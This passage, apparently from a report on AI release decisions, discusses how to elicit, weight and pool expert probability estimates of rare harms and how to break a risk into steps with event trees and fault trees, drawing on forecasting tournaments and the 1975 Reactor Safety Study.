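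Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes in which nine specialists answered 13 seed questions, on matters such as the weight of fish landed, and 41 target questions. The specialists' calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. Combining their answers with equal weights gave a score of 0.04, while weighting them by performance gave 0.93. The performance-weighted combination used only two of the nine experts. Its central estimates were similar to those from equal weights, but the equal-weight ranges were 34% wider on average. A company that ignored seven of nine specialists would need to explain why to its board, particularly if the seven included its own head of security.

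### The dispute over performance weights

Performance weights can easily do well when tested on the same seed questions used to calculate them. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, by Colson and Cooke (2017), reports that they beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies in this kind of test. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that such comparisons judge Cooke's method by its own measure and on its own questions. A fairer, out-of-sample test calculates the weights from some of the seed questions and scores the combined estimates on the rest.

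Robert Clemen tested performance weights in 2008 by leaving out one question at a time. They did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which chance could easily explain. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the work to 40.

Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against his method. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands equally often on each side. The two experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail from the record gives the expert who favours heads four times the weight of the other. The combined forecast for the missing tail is then only 32%. The bias is real, but the coin example uses a simpler weighting rule than the classical model, so it doesn't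 show how large the bias was in the critics' results.

Colson and Cooke instead calculated weights from every possible subset containing 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights on the product of calibration and information in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 0.1% of the time. The advantage came entirely from information, which was about double that of equal weights, while calibration was about 75% of the equal-weight score. Results varied a lot between studies, and in one from San Diego the performance-weighted combination scored less than half as well as the equal-weight one.

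The method gives narrower ranges but somewhat worse calibration. That trade-off may be good for estimating fish stocks, but it is doubtful for a release decision, where a range that wrongly stops short of the company's limit could lead to a harmful release. Colson and Cooke suggest that equal weights may be the better choice when performance weights fail a study's out-of-sample test.

The number of seed questions matters too. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Most of the 33 studies had ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 and warn against reading much into small differences between scores. In one of their examples, two experts give identical ranges and differ only in four medians,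 but score 0.83 and 0.39. Hanea and Nane regard both as well calibrated, but if their information scores were equal, the model would still give the first expert more than twice the weight of the second.

Adding questions helps less when the answers share a cause. If cyberattacks surge in one autumn, the answers to every seed question about that autumn come out high, and a calibrated expert can miss many of them because of a single surprise. In Calleo's simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies with 18 to 21 seed questions, the questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Calleo also calculates that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can carry more information than about 15 independent ones. AI-related seed questions probably have this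 problem badly, since many of them depend on how fast the models improve.

The classical model is also designed for continuous quantities, such as costs and percentages, whereas a release decision needs the probability of an event. Hanea and Nane note that the version for event probabilities needs many more seed questions, has rarely been used, and isn't in the standard software. A developer therefore can't simply use the classical model to combine the panel's 1%, 2% and 8%. The model could still help estimate quantities earlier in the chain, such as the number of groups that try an attack or the share of attempts that safeguards block.

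Even then, using seed questions assumes that people who do well on them will also do well on the target questions. That is plausible when both concern next year's ransomware, but much less certain when the seed questions concern ordinary crime and the target is an attack without precedent. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call for structured elicitation with calibration in AI risk models, but they also list calibrated expert judgement at scale among the methods still to be developed. A few seed questions are still worth including, because it is useful for the developer to know if an expert misses seven out of ten.

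### Whom to ask

The example event calls for two kinds of knowledge. Model specialists know what the system can do with its tools and how its safeguards fail. Harm specialists, such as incident responders, insurers and people who study criminal groups, know what attackers lack and why billion-dollar attacks are rare. Few people know both subjects well, and reputation doesn't reliably identify them. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six expert panels in which the experts' ratings of each other correlated with years of experience and publication records, but not with performance.

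Deep knowledge of a field does not guarantee good forecasts about it either. The nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 novices, who had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several language models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would finish all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

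| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |

The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were furthest off. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. However, the groups of forecasters were small, and the differences between them weren't statistically significant. The trial also leaves unclear how much the models helped, since the percentages work out to about five people finishing in one group and four in the other. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which reports the trial, estimates from the pooled data that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A forecaster who expected modest help may therefore have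 been right, but one who expected 40% of novices to finish was wrong.

*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk* discusses a 2022 tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, in which the superforecasters generally gave lower estimates of biological risk than the biorisk experts did. The superforecasters may have been less alarmist or may have known less biology, and most of the outcomes that could settle the question are not yet known.

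A sensible panel for the example event would include all three groups, each answering mainly the questions it knows about. Model specialists would estimate how often the safeguards fail, and harm specialists would estimate what attackers could do after a failure. Superforecasters could answer both questions, as a check on specialists who are too close to the subject. Whether a criminal group decides to attempt a billion-dollar attack depends heavily on how people behave, and Colson and Cooke caution that there may be no expertise in predicting such outcomes, which applies to everyone on the panel.

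### Conditional questions and the 2025 epidemic study

Conditional questions let people contribute when they have only some of the relevant knowledge. A virologist who can't predict AI progress can still estimate how dangerous the world would be if AI reached a stated level. The Forecasting Research Institute used this approach in its epidemic survey, the source of the earlier conditional forecast. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the 46 experts and 22 superforecasters gave their probability of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and then under 13 scenarios about AI capabilities.

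The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers and reports that the superforecasters gave similar answers to the capability scenarios.

| Condition | Median expert's probability for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
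| The same, with safeguards and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last two rows make the comparison that a release decision needs, because they hold the capability fixed and change only the protection. But the 0.4% assumes that frontier models have private weights and protections against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and that major economies require companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. A developer controls only its own safeguards, so the 0.4% doesn't measure what it can achieve alone. To get an estimate it could use, it would have to ask experts about its own measures separately, with everyone else's held at their present level.

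The survey also showed a gap between knowledge of biological harm and knowledge of AI capabilities. Of the 46 experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, but neither field covers what AI can do. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so in April 2025, two months after the survey closed.

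An expert who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes the test can't consistently give AI more than a 20% chance of passing, since 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. Once AI has passed, the overall estimate is out of date and the expert's 1.5% estimate applies.

Yet forecasters don't seem to have raised their estimates that much. Parry and colleagues ran their survey some time after August 2025, and their median forecaster also gave 0.3% for a human-caused outbreak in 2028. This was despite a slightly wider definition and the fact that models had already matched the virologists. The panels were different, so individual forecasters may not have been inconsistent. But someone who says "if AI passes this test, I'll be five times as worried" may be picturing a world in which AI has also advanced in many other ways. If a model passes early, that person may decide that the test was easier than it looked.

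Conditions therefore need to be specific and close to the decision. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI progress estimated that a deadly AI-related catastrophe was about five times as likely in a world of rapid progress as in a slow one, but a developer can't do much with that when deciding on one release. For the example event, a developer could ask its experts what probability they would give if outside testers failed to get around the safeguards in two weeks, and what they would give if the testers succeeded on the first day. If the experts answer before the testing begins, nobody can reinterpret a bad result after seeing it.

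The analyst should also calculate the difference between each expert's estimates with and without the release, then take the median of those differences. Suppose three experts give 1%, 2% and 10% for a $1 billion cyber incident involving any AI model if the developer withholds its model, and 4%, 2% and 10% if it releases the model. The medians are 2% and 4%, so the release appears to add two percentage points. But two of the three experts think it adds nothing, so the median of the three differences is zero.

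## Combining experts who disagree

A company needs a single probability to compare with a limit on risk, so someone has to combine the experts' estimates. Suppose three experts have read the definition carefully and put the probability of the example event at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Common formulas give combined estimates ranging from about 0.1% to 6%.

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n | 3.7% |
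| Performance-weighted mean | w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where the weights add up to 1 | 1.4% or 6.3%, with the weights discussed below |
| Median | The middle answer | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n) | 1.03% |
| Extremised geometric mean | (Pooled odds)^γ, with γ above 1 | 0.11% if γ = 1.5 |

Here p is an expert's probability and o is the same probability written as odds, p / (1 − p). The three experts' odds are 1 to 999, 1 to 99 and 1 to 9. Their product is 1 to 890,109, and its cube root is about 1 to 96, a probability of about 1.03%.

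### When each rule is right

The arithmetic mean is right when the experts describe alternative situations, only one of which is real. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of a claim about "Cambridge" that has a 30% chance of being true if it means the English city and an 80% chance if it means the one in Massachusetts. If the two are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true. Similarly, one expert on cyberattacks may think attackers mainly lack skill, which the model supplies, while another thinks they mainly lack safe ways to collect the money, which it doesn't supply. If the developer can't tell which expert is right, it can average their estimates.

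The mean barely changes when a low estimate gets even lower. If the first expert's estimate fell from 0.1% to 0.0001%, the mean would fall only from 3.70% to 3.67%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall tenfold, to 0.10%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers this sensitivity an advantage of the geometric mean because it gives weight to experts' low probabilities. However, it also lets a single estimate of 0% force the pooled value to 0%.

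*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets the geometric mean of odds as an average of the experts' evidence. For two experts, Tammet and colleagues show that it gives exactly the right answer if both are repeating the same evidence. It is also right if their evidence is independent but both overstate it by a certain amount, for example by reporting odds of 16 to 1 when the evidence justifies 4 to 1. Experts are often overconfident, which makes the second condition more plausible.

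The median has the longest history. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that around 800 people at an English fair had guessed the weight of an ox, and that their median guess was 1,207 pounds against a true weight of 1,198. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) points out that a few absurd guesses would not have changed the median, and that an average means little if the choice of scale is arbitrary. The estimates of 3.7% and 1.03% differ only because of scale, since the geometric mean of odds is an ordinary average taken on a logarithmic scale. The median is 1% on either scale. But it would also be 1% if the third expert had said 90%, and a developer should probably want to know about an estimate that high.

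With performance weights, such as those from Cooke's classical model, the combined estimate depends almost entirely on the weight given to the expert who said 10%. Weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, from the lowest answer to the highest, give 1.4%, and the reverse order gives 6.3%. The developer would need good evidence about that expert's record.

### Extremising and the missing base rate

Extremising usually means pushing a pooled probability away from 50%, towards the nearer of 0% and 100%. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015) explain in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* why this can help. Forecasters who each know only part of the evidence are rightly cautious, and averaging their forecasts preserves that caution even though together they know more. Several studies have found that extremising improves forecasts of international events. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*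 (2021) proves that, in a model where experts forecast quantities, extremising by a suitable fixed factor beats plain averaging.

For a rare event, though, 50% is the wrong point to push away from. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, describe extremising as a move away from the marginal mean, which for a yes-or-no event is its base rate. Tammet and colleagues give a formula that does this for two experts who start from the same base rate π and then see independent evidence:

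combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π) / π

A third expert adds another factor of o₃ × (1 − π) / π. If the three experts answer 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the result depends heavily on the base rate.

| Base rate all three started from | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 53% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 0.27% |

The 53% is correct if everyone started at 0.1%. In that case, the first expert found nothing to change that estimate, and the other two found separate signs of danger that together are much stronger than either alone. If everyone started at 2% instead, two of the three experts found reassuring evidence.

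So a developer has to know the base rate to extremise properly, and twenty releases without the event barely help it distinguish a rate of 0.1% from 1%. It also has to know how much evidence the experts share. In one of Tammet and colleagues' simulations, two forecasters each had one private observation and one shared observation. The best single value of γ was only 1.2, compared with 2 for fully independent evidence, and even using 1.2 left a sizeable error. Extremising looks like a bad idea for the example event, because pushing the estimate further from 50% would produce a reassuringly small number even though the developer doesn't know the base rate.

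### The formula can decide the release

A developer with a 2% limit would block the release if it used the arithmetic mean and allow it if it used the median. If the limit were 1%, the median would equal the limit, and the geometric mean of odds, at 1.03%, would exceed it by too small a margin to be meaningful.

This happens because release limits are far from 50%. Tammet and colleagues prove that, with two forecasts, the mean, the geometric mean of odds and the plain product of odds always fall on the same side of 50%. They can fall on different sides of other cut-offs. In a simulated choice between sending an AI's answer for human review and releasing it, the forecasters had independent evidence, so multiplying their odds was the right rule. Averaging instead did no harm when review cost half as much as the fault it would prevent, but it raised the avoidable expense by about 10% when review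 cost a fifth as much as the fault.

For a release decision, the arithmetic mean seems the most defensible default when the experts hold incompatible pictures of the world and nobody can say which is best. Suppose three experts put the probability of an event at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and that over 3,000 such releases, each expert's estimate is correct for a different 1,000. The event would follow 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 releases, or 3.7%, which is the mean of the three estimates. A developer that relied on the median would have expected 30.

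One person can control the mean. If the third expert said 50% in order to stop the release, the mean would rise to 17%. Similarly, an employee who wants the launch to go ahead could pull a geometric mean down by saying 0.0001%. Neither answer would move the median. Dietrich and List, who study this kind of strategic answer among other problems, conclude that the median does reasonably well overall. The median is a sensible choice when several panel members have a stake in the result.

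The developer should commit to a rule before the experts answer. Otherwise it can try all five and report a result that is below the limit.

Pooling can also go wrong when experts estimate a risk in pieces. Dietrich and List show this with three economists who each make consistent forecasts of productivity, employment and GDP, but the medians of their forecasts are inconsistent. The same can happen with the example event.

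| Expert | Chance of a serious attempt | Chance that it succeeds | Chance of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Second | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Third | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 1% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 5%, but the median of the experts' own totals is 1%. Finishing each expert's calculation before pooling is usually safer, as with the paired forecasts with and without a release, because it preserves the connections between that expert's beliefs. The second expert, for instance, may think attempts are rare because only capable groups would try.

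### How far apart experts are

Experts' probability estimates about AI can differ by more than a factor of a hundred. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose biological forecasts appear earlier in this report, also covered AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers. Its 169 participants forecast from June to October in four stages, first alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for good written explanations of their forecasts. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 any time soon, so the organisers scored the long-run questions with reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

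Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median forecasts of AI catastrophe and extinction from about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters. Catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
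| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The tournament's best-known numbers cover extinction from every cause, not only AI. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

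The two groups' estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI differed by a factor of 200 for 2030 and a factor of 8 for 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of argument did not materially change either group's views. They think people may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views because a wrong forecast for 2100 would not embarrass them. In support, they note that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

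People who did well at reciprocal scoring, which tests how well they guess other people's views, gave lower risks. Among AI experts, the top fifth had a median of 0.24% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, against 3% for the whole group. This is a weak reason to prefer the lower number, because the top fifth was five people and nobody has established that those who guess others' views well also forecast accurately over decades. Accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions doesn't settle the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between that accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

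The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent April and May 2023 reading, debating and holding video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The central question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

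The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Much of even this small convergence was due to events outside the project. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited policymakers' response to AI. The organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the field as a whole, but the fact that it persisted is informative.

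In these 22 forecasts, every sceptic finished at 2% or lower and every concerned participant at 2.4% or higher. The median is therefore 2.2%, which falls between the forecasts of the two most moderate participants and is far from nearly everyone else's. The pooled estimate also depends on who is invited. The mean is about 12%, but it would have been about 8% with twice as many sceptics as concerned participants and the same average within each camp.

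The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the source of several earlier figures, was the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It defined an AI catastrophe in nearly the same way as the tournament. The institute gives the median expert's unconditional forecasts, and its account of the wave adds forecasts that assume slow or rapid AI progress.

| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
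|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The unconditional estimate of 5% by 2100 is less than half of what the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022. The two studies asked different people, so this difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried. Superforecasters aren't always less worried than experts, either. On the panel's question about a much smaller harm event by 2050, superforecasters gave 70% and experts gave 62%.

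### Why they disagree

Some disagreement arises only because experts are answering different questions. Experts in a survey described by the University of Queensland (2026) thought that 18 of 24 AI risks were each more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes within five years if nobody acted to reduce them. These estimates are far above 0.3% by 2030 partly because the survey counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights as catastrophic, while the 0.3% estimate was for the death of a tenth of humanity. The survey's estimates also assumed that nobody acted. When the experts assumed pragmatic mitigations instead, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to 5.

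No pooling formula can correct for an expert who misread the question, so the developer has to find misreadings before pooling. In the earlier Delphi example, the mean fell from 5.7% to 3.2% between rounds, mainly because the policy researcher had corrected a misreading, while the median stayed at 2%. The choice between mean and median therefore mattered much less in the second round.

Experts may also disagree because they have seen different evidence. A model evaluator has seen the test results, and an incident responder has handled cases that never became public. The best remedy is to share all the evidence with every expert. Where confidentiality prevents that, the developer should at least find out who has seen what. However, missing information doesn't seem to explain much of the long-run dispute about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues found that both camps could summarise each other's arguments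 well.

The remaining disagreement was closer to a difference in world view. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the many species that died out after more intelligent humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88%. Yet the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant in 2045. Their forecasts for a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 30% and 40%.

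The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. On average, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. Each camp's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their views: superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group.

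Experts' 12-month forecasts about cybercrime should be easier to combine. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed on short-term AI developments while disagreeing about extinction, and a question that resolves next year depends less on theories about the next century. The developer can still use the conditional questions about safeguard tests described earlier to look for cruxes. If the person who estimates 10% would drop to 2% after a two-week attack on the safeguards failed, the test is worth running. Further discussion probably won't help if no test result would change their estimate.

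### Reporting the spread

Three experts who say 0.9%, 1% and 1.1% have the same median as three who say 0.1%, 1% and 10%. A board that sees only "1%" can't tell these panels apart, although one expert in the second puts the risk at ten times that figure. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of methods for clinical trials, notes that the median represents a "typical" expert but that it is unclear how the median accounts for uncertainty. It also mentions a suggestion to split experts into optimistic and pessimistic groups when they differ greatly. For the adversarial collaboration, that would mean reporting 0.12% and 20%, which is far more informative than 2.2%.

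Pooling experts' estimates gives decision-makers the single probability they need, and it generally improves accuracy. In the tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's. If the developer reports only the spread, decision-makers can pick whichever expert suits them. So the developer should report both the pooled value and the spread, along with each expert's answer and reasons.

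The spread is most useful when the limit falls inside it. With a limit of 0.05%, all three experts in the example would stop the release, so their hundredfold disagreement would not affect the decision. Some sceptics in the adversarial collaboration made a similar point about AI policy, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

A narrow spread, though, may only mean that the experts read the same things. Satopää and colleagues imagine a basket with one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it. Two forecasters each see one flip land heads, and each puts the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the right combined answer is still 2/3. If they saw different flips, it is 4/5. Because the forecasts are identical in both cases, no formula that uses only the forecasts can give the right answer in both.

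In the AI debate, too, eleven people from either camp probably supply far fewer than eleven independent opinions. The concerned participants came through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and the wider effective altruism community. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

A release panel may be worse off, because almost all information about an unreleased model comes from its developer. Suppose four experts rely on the same internal test report and estimate 0.1%, while a fifth uses outside incident data and estimates 10%. The median is 0.1% and the mean is about 2.1%. Counting the four as one expert raises the mean to about 5%. This correction is crude, since the four may have reasoned differently about the report, and the report may be better evidence than the incident data.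 The developer can debate whether to apply the correction only if it has asked each expert to list their sources.

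## Breaking the risk into steps

An expert who gives the example event 2% has answered several questions at once, including how many criminals will try, how often the safeguards will stop them and how often an attack costs a billion dollars. Decomposition means splitting one hard probability into several easier quantities and then recombining them. When several steps must all happen, the chain rule of probability says how to recombine them:

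P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps. An expert who estimates how often attacks succeed should therefore consider only attacks that have already got past the safeguards. The people behind those attacks are probably more skilled than the average attacker, so they will probably succeed more often.

### Event trees and fault trees

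An event tree applies the chain rule forwards in time. The analyst starts with a triggering event, such as a burst pipe in a nuclear reactor, and then asks whether each barrier holds, one after another. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome, and the probability of the path is the product of the probabilities along it.

A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted outcome, such as a failure of the reactor's emergency cooling, to the combinations of faults that could produce it. An AND gate means that all the faults below it must occur, and an OR gate means that one is enough. For two independent faults:

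AND: p₁ × p₂

OR: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

If each fault has a probability of 10%, the AND gate gives 1% and the OR gate gives 19%.

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large study to combine them with event trees. The Commission had much the same problem as an AI developer has now, because the kind of accident that worried people most had not yet happened at any commercial reactor. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led a team that analysed two plants in detail. For a burst pipe, for instance, the team asked whether the plant would have electric power, whether the emergency cooling would work, whether the plant would remove radioactive material from the air inside, and whether the containment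 building would stay intact. When the team had few records of failed pumps and valves, it questioned experts.

The team estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. In its summary, it estimated that 100 reactors would have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing an accident that killed at least 1,000 people, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many.

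A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported on the study in 1978. It supported the use of event trees and fault trees but concluded that the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainty around its probabilities, though it couldn't tell whether they were too high or too low. Among its reasons were poor data and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several parts at once. When two pumps each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000 if the failures are independent, and 1 in 100 if whatever stops one always stops the other. In such cases Rasmussen's team sometimes took the geometric mean of the two limits, which here is 1 in 1,000. This is only a compromise, and the true chance could be ten times higher.

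Safety systems can fail together from a common cause. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled many safety systems that were supposed to back each other up.

In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. At the study's estimated rate, even 500 years of reactor operation would have had only about a 2.5% chance of a core melt. One accident can't refute a small probability, though, and the study had correctly identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as major sources of risk. Both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. The study seems to have been considerably better at identifying weak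 points than at estimating how likely they were to cause an accident.

### The example event

For the example event, the developer might use four inputs. All of them are invented.

| Step | Input | Number remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts within 12 months of general release | 20 | 20 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 0.3 | 6 |
| Share of those that succeed | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Share of successes that cost more than $1 billion and wouldn't have done so without AI | 0.02 | 0.006 |

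The last row includes the condition about AI because the definition of the example event requires it. Without that condition, the calculation would also count attacks in which the model gave the attackers only trivial help.

The result, 0.006, is an expected number of events, not a probability. If the events are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.006), or about 0.6%. The two are nearly equal when the expected number is small, but the probability falls further below the expected number as it grows. For example, an expected number of 1 gives a probability of only 63%.

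Any of these steps can have its own fault tree. Suppose attackers can get past the safeguards with a jailbreak (0.15), by splitting the work into requests that look harmless (0.12), or by taking over an account with looser rules (0.06). If these routes are independent, an OR gate gives the probability that at least one works as 1 − 0.85 × 0.88 × 0.94, or about 0.3.

Under release to vetted users, suppose there are only 2 serious attempts. If nothing else changes, the probability of at least one event falls to about 0.06%. But the attackers who get past vetting may be the most capable ones. If the two remaining groups succeed at a rate of 0.25 rather than 0.05, the probability is 0.3%, and vetting has halved the risk instead of dividing it by ten.

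The calculation for general release gives less than a third of the Delphi panel's median estimate of 2%. To reach 2% by changing one input, the developer would have to assume about 67 attempts a year or a severity share of nearly 0.07. It can show the experts both numbers and ask whether they had either in mind or simply felt that 2% was about right.

The inputs are also uncertain. The expert who earlier estimated 20 groups gave a range, which the analyst widened to 5 to 80 to reach 90% confidence. With the other inputs fixed, that range gives a probability between 0.15% and 2.4%. If each of the other three inputs could also be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, and the errors are independent, the range grows to roughly 0.06% to 6%. Reporting "0.6%" without that range would repeat the mistake the Lewis group found in the reactor study.

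### When the steps depend on each other

Suppose a harm requires three steps, each with an average probability of 0.1. Multiplying these gives 0.001. But suppose an analyst thinks the world's defences are equally likely to be weak or strong. If they are weak, every step has a probability of 0.19, and the product is about 0.0069. If they are strong, every step has a probability of 0.01, and the product is 0.000001. The average of the two products is about 0.0034, so multiplying the average probabilities understates the risk by a factor of more than three.

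Uncertainty causes this error only when the steps share it. If each step's probability were equally likely to be 0.19 or 0.01, independently of the others, the average product would be 0.001. Most of that average would come from the one case in eight where all three steps have the high value. In the other seven cases, the product would be below 0.0004. An analyst could then truthfully report both that the risk is probably under 0.04% and that it averages 0.1%. The average is the right number for a release decision because the developer doesn't know which case it is in, though finding out would be very valuable.

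In the example event, a jailbreak posted online could easily raise both the number of attempts and the chance that each gets past the safeguards. Suppose there is a 30% chance of such a jailbreak. If one is posted, the news attracts attackers, who make 60 serious attempts and get past the safeguards every time. Otherwise, there are 3 attempts and the safeguards stop them all. The averages are still about 20 attempts and a 0.3 chance of getting past the safeguards, but the expected number of events is now 0.3 × 60 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.018, three times the earlier result. The probability of at least one event is about 1.7%. Accounting for the dependence between the two steps closes most of the gap with the panel's median.

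The chain rule still holds in this case, but 0.3 is the wrong input. Of the 20 attempts expected on average, 18 take place in the world with the public jailbreak, so about 90% of attempts get past the safeguards. A developer that needs this share could easily ask an expert how likely the safeguards are to fail instead, and the expert could reasonably say 30%.

Dependence between steps can also lower a risk. If skilled attackers mostly choose well-defended targets because those have the most money, multiplying an average attacker's skill by an average target's weakness may overestimate the risk. In AI risk models, dependence that raises the risk seems more common, because a more capable model can help with every step at once and a single mistake about its abilities will distort all the inputs in the same direction.

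### Whether splitting improves judgement

The psychologist Donald MacGregor and the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong tested decomposition on questions whose answers they could look up. In experiments published in 1994, 280 people made 1,078 estimates across ten problems, either estimating the answer directly or estimating parts that were then multiplied together. Decomposition improved accuracy when the answer was both extreme and very uncertain, but often made estimates worse on other problems. They also reanalysed older experiments, in which decomposition had helped with nine problems whose answers were extreme and very uncertain, but not with six others.

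A release risk is uncertain and extreme, in that it is very small, but this line of research mostly used large quantities, such as the number of packs of Polaroid film Americans bought in a year. People know something about the parts of that problem, such as how many families there are, but hardly anyone has a feel for the share of successful cyberattacks that cost over $1 billion. The experiments are therefore decent evidence for splitting up an estimate of the number of attempts, but much weaker evidence for splitting up a tiny probability.

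Splitting a risk into steps helps partly because errors can cancel. If someone's estimates for four steps are each typically wrong by a factor of 3, and the errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 9. If all four errors are in the same direction, it will be wrong by a factor of 81, which may well be worse than a direct guess.

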